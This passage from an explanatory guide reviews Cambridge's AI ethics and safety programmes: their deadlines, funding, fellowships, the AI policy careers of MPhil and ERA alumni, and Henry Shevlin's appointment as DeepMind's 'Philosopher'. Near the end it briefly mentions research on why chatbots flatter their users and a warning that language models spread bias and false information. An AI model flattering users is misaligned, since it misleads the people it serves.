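The funding deadline is 8 December 2026 for all three courses, despite CFI's later closing date, so anyone who applies to CFI in spring 2027 may have to find money elsewhere. The University of Cambridge describes the PhD as a natural next step for graduates of CFI's MPhil and the MSt, but assesses them on the same terms as other applicants.

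For 2027 entry, the *PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* at the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) takes four years full-time or up to seven part-time. The 2025 commercial listing gave its length as three years.

### Doctorates through other departments

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) notes that students can also work with its researchers through other departments. These students apply to the department rather than to ITH.

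The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship* (August 2026) advertised a PhD in the Department of Engineering on using AI to advise crop farmers, supported by the company Hutchinsons and the charity LEAF. It offered British students their fees and a stipend. One of the two contacts was Per Ola Kristensson, who co-directs CHIA, but the advertisement mentioned neither CHIA nor ITH. A prospective student who looked only at ITH's own courses would have missed this PhD.

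Researchers in other departments can also supervise CHIA's students. CHIA's lists of supervisors and possible co-supervisors include professors of comparative cognition, planetary computing and applied mathematics.

For a student interested in AI safety, the choice of supervisor may therefore matter more than the name of the degree. Depending on the project, a doctorate in computer science or philosophy might suit them better than any of the three ITH courses.

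### Research jobs and fellowships

CSER's Grantham-funded research associate job can last about two years, as CSER planned interviews for early September 2026 and had funding until 30 September 2028. The researcher will do independent research, publish it, and organise and speak at workshops and conferences. Teaching is not among the main duties. CSER wanted someone with a PhD in a technical field, which could be anything from economics to climate science, and would consider part-time applicants.

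Other research jobs at the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) may involve more work with students. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) supervise MPhil dissertations, and the University suggests that applicants look for possible supervisors among CFI's research fellows. CFI's *AI*, which introduces its programme on long-term AI safety, lists three research fellows who are also student advisors. There are also separate teaching jobs. ITH's *People* lists teaching fellows at CHIA alongside research associates and research fellows. William Chan, a teaching fellow at CFI, has taught on both the MSt and the MPhil, according to the Institute of Continuing Education's *Residentials in Cambridge*.

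A research fellow has not necessarily won a named fellowship, for which candidates propose their own project and compete for an outside funder's money to work at a centre. Neither ITH nor its centres appear to run a standing scheme of this kind. In *external fellowships*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) says only that outside schemes are "sometimes" available, and its example is several years old.

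For the 2024 Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship at CFI, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, paid half of the fellow's salary for three years, at £26,000 a year, and up to £6,000 a year towards research expenses. The Isaac Newton Trust, a Cambridge funder, paid the other half through an internal competition, which candidates had to win before applying to the Leverhulme Trust. CFI strongly encouraged candidates to find a mentor at the centre before entering the competition. CFI's safety programme has also included a holder of a Future Leaders Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder.

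A fellowship gives a researcher more freedom than a job on someone else's grant, but it is still temporary. Permanent academic jobs do come up at ITH. In December 2024, for example, CFI advertised a permanent assistant professorship in the social science of AI, with a salary of £46,485 to £58,596 (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI*, 2024).

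## Do these programmes lead people into AI policy and safety work?

At least five former students of CFI's full-time MPhil have taken jobs in AI policy or safety, including two at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. It is hard to tell how typical these five are, or how much the degree influenced their careers.

### No destination figures

On its MPhil website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls the course a "launchpad" for doctoral research, policy roles and jobs at AI companies. University of Cambridge Professional and Continuing Education says some MSt students hope to move into jobs more focused on ethics or policy. Neither says how many students go on to do these things, so an applicant can't look up, for example, what share of a year group works on AI governance two years after graduating. The master's courses at CSER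 and CHIA are too new for such figures to mean much.

The remaining evidence is student profiles, testimonials, alumni lists and online biographies. Most of these over-represent people with impressive jobs, because a university is unlikely to ask an unemployed graduate for a testimonial. The student profiles are the exception, because CFI published them when the students arrived.

### The MPhil class of 2023–24

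The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Current Students* profiles 27 students in the first MPhil class. Nine of them named AI governance or regulation, AI safety or alignment, or extreme risks from AI as an interest. Only three of the nine mentioned alignment or extreme risks. Including students who mentioned safety, law or policy only for particular uses of AI, such as medicine or self-driving cars, would add several more to the nine.

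The other 18 were interested in topics such as machine consciousness, bias, creativity and education. Most of the class didn't come to Cambridge to work on safety or governance, so the course wouldn't have failed if most of them now did something else.

At least three of the nine later worked in the field. Jai Patel joined AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Edward Kembery went to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Sumaya Nur Adan became an AI Risk Advisor in the UK government's science and technology department, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*. Three out of 27 is a minimum, because others may have similar jobs without publicising them. But all three had named governance or regulation as an interest at the start of the course.

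In May 2024, near the end of the course, Patel wrote on the University of Cambridge admissions site that he had expected to wait many years for a career in AI, because competition was fierce and openings were scarce. Instead, he already had a full-time job at AISI and offers of research fellowships. He credited the network of people he had met and "the signal of the masters programme". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists him as a contributor.

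People in a student's network can tell him about a job or recommend him for it. The degree also acts as a signal, mainly showing employers that Cambridge chose him from a strong field and that he finished the course. That signal can get someone a job even if the course taught him nothing, but Patel says the course taught him to see connections between topics that specialists often missed.

His network also extended beyond CFI. In the full statement he calls the MPhil the "anchor" that introduced him to leading academics, a lively student AI community and a city with many technical people. CFI's shortened version leaves this out, so a reader might think he meant only the people on the course.

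The class was also lucky in its timing. Another student, Joseph Fennell, pointed out that the government announced AISI a month after they started, so they were looking for work just as a new public body needed staff. He also mentioned help from careers clinics and the course leader's emails about PhD openings.

The six MPhil graduates who now run The Algorithmic Majorities Project are a less flattering sample. According to the project's *Meet Our Team*, one of them, Elizabeth Dearden-Williams, is an AI Risk Advisor at AISI. Two are doing PhDs, one teaches maths at a high school in Washington, and two are researchers, one of whom also works as a consultant. They were probably all in the 2024–25 class, because Mathilda Mulert, one of the doctoral students, studied that year and says she met the others on the course. Nobody picked these six for success in AI policy, so they are more informative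 than testimonials. However, most of them study inequality or discrimination, so safety jobs may be rarer among them than in the whole class.

### ERA and the problem of credit

Patel and Kembery also appear in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge for early-career researchers who want to reduce risks from AI. Nandini Shiralkar founded it in 2021 while studying engineering at the University, and ERA says it has supported more than 200 people. Until 2024 its fellows also worked on nuclear war, climate change and other dangers.

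Each fellow does a research project with a mentor, and a research manager helps keep it on track. The summer 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks, from 6 July to 11 September, and was fully funded, according to *ERA*, a notice from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3. In 2024 it lasted eight weeks, and ERA paid fellows about £5,250 for the summer (a rate of £34,125 a year) and gave them free accommodation.

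ERA will run its next round from 18 January to 26 March 2027, which clashes with the MPhil's second term. A full-time student would find it easier to do a summer fellowship after the course.

ERA and ITH are separate organisations with close ties. ERA ran its 2024 fellowship with CFI, CSER and an AI safety laboratory in the engineering department, and ERA (2025) still named CFI as a partner. Jake Charnock, who has the MPhil and was an ERA fellow, now manages governance research at ERA, and its office manager, Libby Simmons, is an MPhil student. Much of ERA's money has come from elsewhere. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended £1.88 million for two fellowship programmes and a conference.

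Patel and Kembery each had a degree and a fellowship, and either could have helped their careers. The order of events gives a little evidence about which mattered. Kembery and Tom Reed signed a November 2024 paper, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*, as ERA fellows, so Kembery probably did the fellowship straight after his MPhil. ERA gives no year for Patel's fellowship, which could have helped him get the AISI job only if it came before May 2024.

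ERA's list also shows that people can enter the field without having been in CFI's first MPhil class. Only two of the 27 former fellows on the list, Patel and Kembery, were in that class. The 27 work at organisations such as AISI, the RAND Corporation and Apollo Research. Reed, for example, is at AISI too but wasn't in the class. ERA chose these 27 from more than 200 because they work on risks from the most advanced AI, so the list doesn't show what a typical fellow goes on to do.

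Both programmes also choose people who were likely to do well anyway, and Adan is the clearest example. Before she started the MPhil, the University of Cambridge's *Sumaya Adan* already described her as an AI governance researcher who had worked with CSER and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She later held a GovAI summer fellowship and, according to IAPS's *Sumaya Nur Adan*, a 2024 fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The degree may well have helped her get these fellowships, but she was already working in the field when she started it.

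ERA may be even more selective than the MPhil. A 2026 fellow's web page, *Awards & Fellowships*, gives the admission rate as 0.5%, so the people ERA admits probably have other good options.

Two former ERA staff members questioned its use of alumni's careers as a reason to concentrate on AI. A former research manager for AI governance said that the AI fellows had been more senior than the others, and that more AI jobs were opening up. A former research manager for climate change added that many of the AI fellows might have ended up in the same roles anyway, and that he knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something similar. He wrote that even when a fellow got a job because of ERA, the person who would otherwise have got it might have been only slightly worse.

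This last argument applies to degrees too. If AISI would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good as Patel, the MPhil made very little difference to the government's work on AI, even though it changed his life a lot. The argument is weaker when employers can't find enough good candidates, because then an extra trained person adds to the number of people doing the work.

Some fellows disagree with the sceptics. One from 2023 told ERA it was "highly likely" that they wouldn't be in their current job without the fellowship. Such comments deserve some weight, because fellows know which introductions led to which interviews. But fellows can't know what would have happened without the programme, and ERA chose which comments to publish.

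Of the three MPhil students, Kembery seems the most likely to have changed direction in Cambridge. He arrived "looking to learn broadly", with interests including language processing, democracy and AI regulation. About a year later, he and Reed were arguing that AI companies should publish procedures for deciding who gets what kind of access to their models. Each programme probably contributed something the other couldn't, since the MPhil gave him time to explore and ERA gave him a project.

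A better test would compare students with applicants who only just missed a place. If the two groups had similar careers five years later, the course probably made little difference. The MSt would suit such a study because it turns away most applicants.

### Changing an existing job

A list of new employers would miss MSt graduates who use the course in the jobs they already have. Jedrzej Niklas, who teaches the course's governance module, said in a November 2025 talk, *Teaching AI Governance Expertise*, that it aims to build a community of "reflective practitioners" and doesn't prescribe methods. In his view, much AI governance happens in everyday decisions inside institutions, such as how to draft a policy or answer a consultation.

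Niklas distinguishes the expertise needed to do technical work from the ability to talk to people in other fields and the ability to judge whose claims to trust. In one of his exercises, students design an ideal "AI governance expert" by choosing among qualities such as skill, legitimacy and lived experience, and find that they can't have them all. A hospital manager who had done this exercise might ask better questions about a diagnostic system while staying in the same job.

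That would be a benefit, but it is hard to observe from outside. The best public example is still the bank employee who, while he was a student, took the subject of his essay to the data protection team. Ganesh and Nyrup don't report that the bank changed anything.

One case is very little evidence about a course that may have around 200 graduates by autumn 2026. Niklas puts the intake at 40 to 60 students a year, and four year groups should have finished by then. The University could ask graduates for one decision at work that they made differently because of the course, and whether they have moved into ethics or policy jobs, as some enrolled to do.

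### From research posts to policy institutes

Research staff have moved into policy too. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Jess Whittlestone was a senior research fellow there from 2018 to 2021. She was also deputy director of AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme on the long-term effects of AI that CFI ran with CSER. She then became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to CNAS's *Dr. Jess Whittlestone*.

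Whittlestone's degrees are from Oxford and Warwick, so Cambridge hired her as a trained researcher. Her time there may still have prepared her for the think tank better than a master's course would have. She spent about three years studying how AI might develop and what governments could do about it, which is close to what a head of AI policy does.

Elizabeth Seger's case is less clear. In 2023 she was a research scholar at GovAI, where she led work on whether companies should release their models openly. She was also a research affiliate of the same CFI and CSER programme, according to *Dr Elizabeth Seger*, a speaker biography from the Battle of Ideas debating festival. Because she held both positions at once, they are evidence that the institutes work together, not that Cambridge trained her for GovAI.

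### A philosopher at Google DeepMind

In the most prominent recent move, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, appointed Henry Shevlin to a new post titled "Philosopher" in May 2026. He works on machine consciousness, people's relationships with AI and readiness for artificial general intelligence. *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*, in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, reported that he would keep teaching and doing research at CFI part-time. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness* described the appointment as part of a trend of AI companies hiring academics in ethics, philosophy and neuroscience.

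Shevlin leads CFI's education programme and helped to found both the MSt and the MPhil. According to his CV, he has taught 11 postgraduate modules, including one on AI safety and existential risk, and has supervised more than 30 master's dissertations since 2023. He has also sat on hiring committees for ten teaching staff.

Students could gain a good deal from this, because Shevlin can see how a company makes some of its decisions about what its models should do, and may be able to influence them, while outsiders often have to guess. DeepMind has a precedent in the political philosopher Iason Gabriel, who joined in 2017. His work on why chatbots flatter their users has affected how Google trains its Gemini models, according to *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. His team also warned in 2021 that language models could spread bias and false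 information. Shevlin could teach students how such work is done and how often a company ignores it.

Shevlin now works for DeepMind, whose conduct his students may want to criticise. In 2025, as Varsity noted, 60 MPs signed a letter expressing concern that DeepMind had broken international safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. That would be a good dissertation topic for an MPhil student interested in governance, but she might hesitate to take it to a supervisor who works for DeepMind, particularly if she hoped to work there herself. Shevlin may also know relevant facts that he isn't free to tell her.

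Huxiu reports that DeepMind's researchers have had considerably less freedom to do pure research since ChatGPT's success pushed Google to compete. It also reports that Google has agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind's founders made a ban on military use a condition of selling the company to Google in 2014. If the founders couldn't hold Google to that condition, a part-time academic shouldn't rely on informal assurances about his independence.

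None of this shows that Shevlin has softened his teaching or his views, and Varsity quoted nobody who thought he would. His CV lists a $50,000 gift from Google in 2022 for research on language models and empathy, so his links with the company also predate the job. He makes both the gift and the job public, so students can take them into account. CFI could reduce the remaining risk by giving any dissertation about Google to another supervisor and keeping him out of decisions on funding from AI companies.
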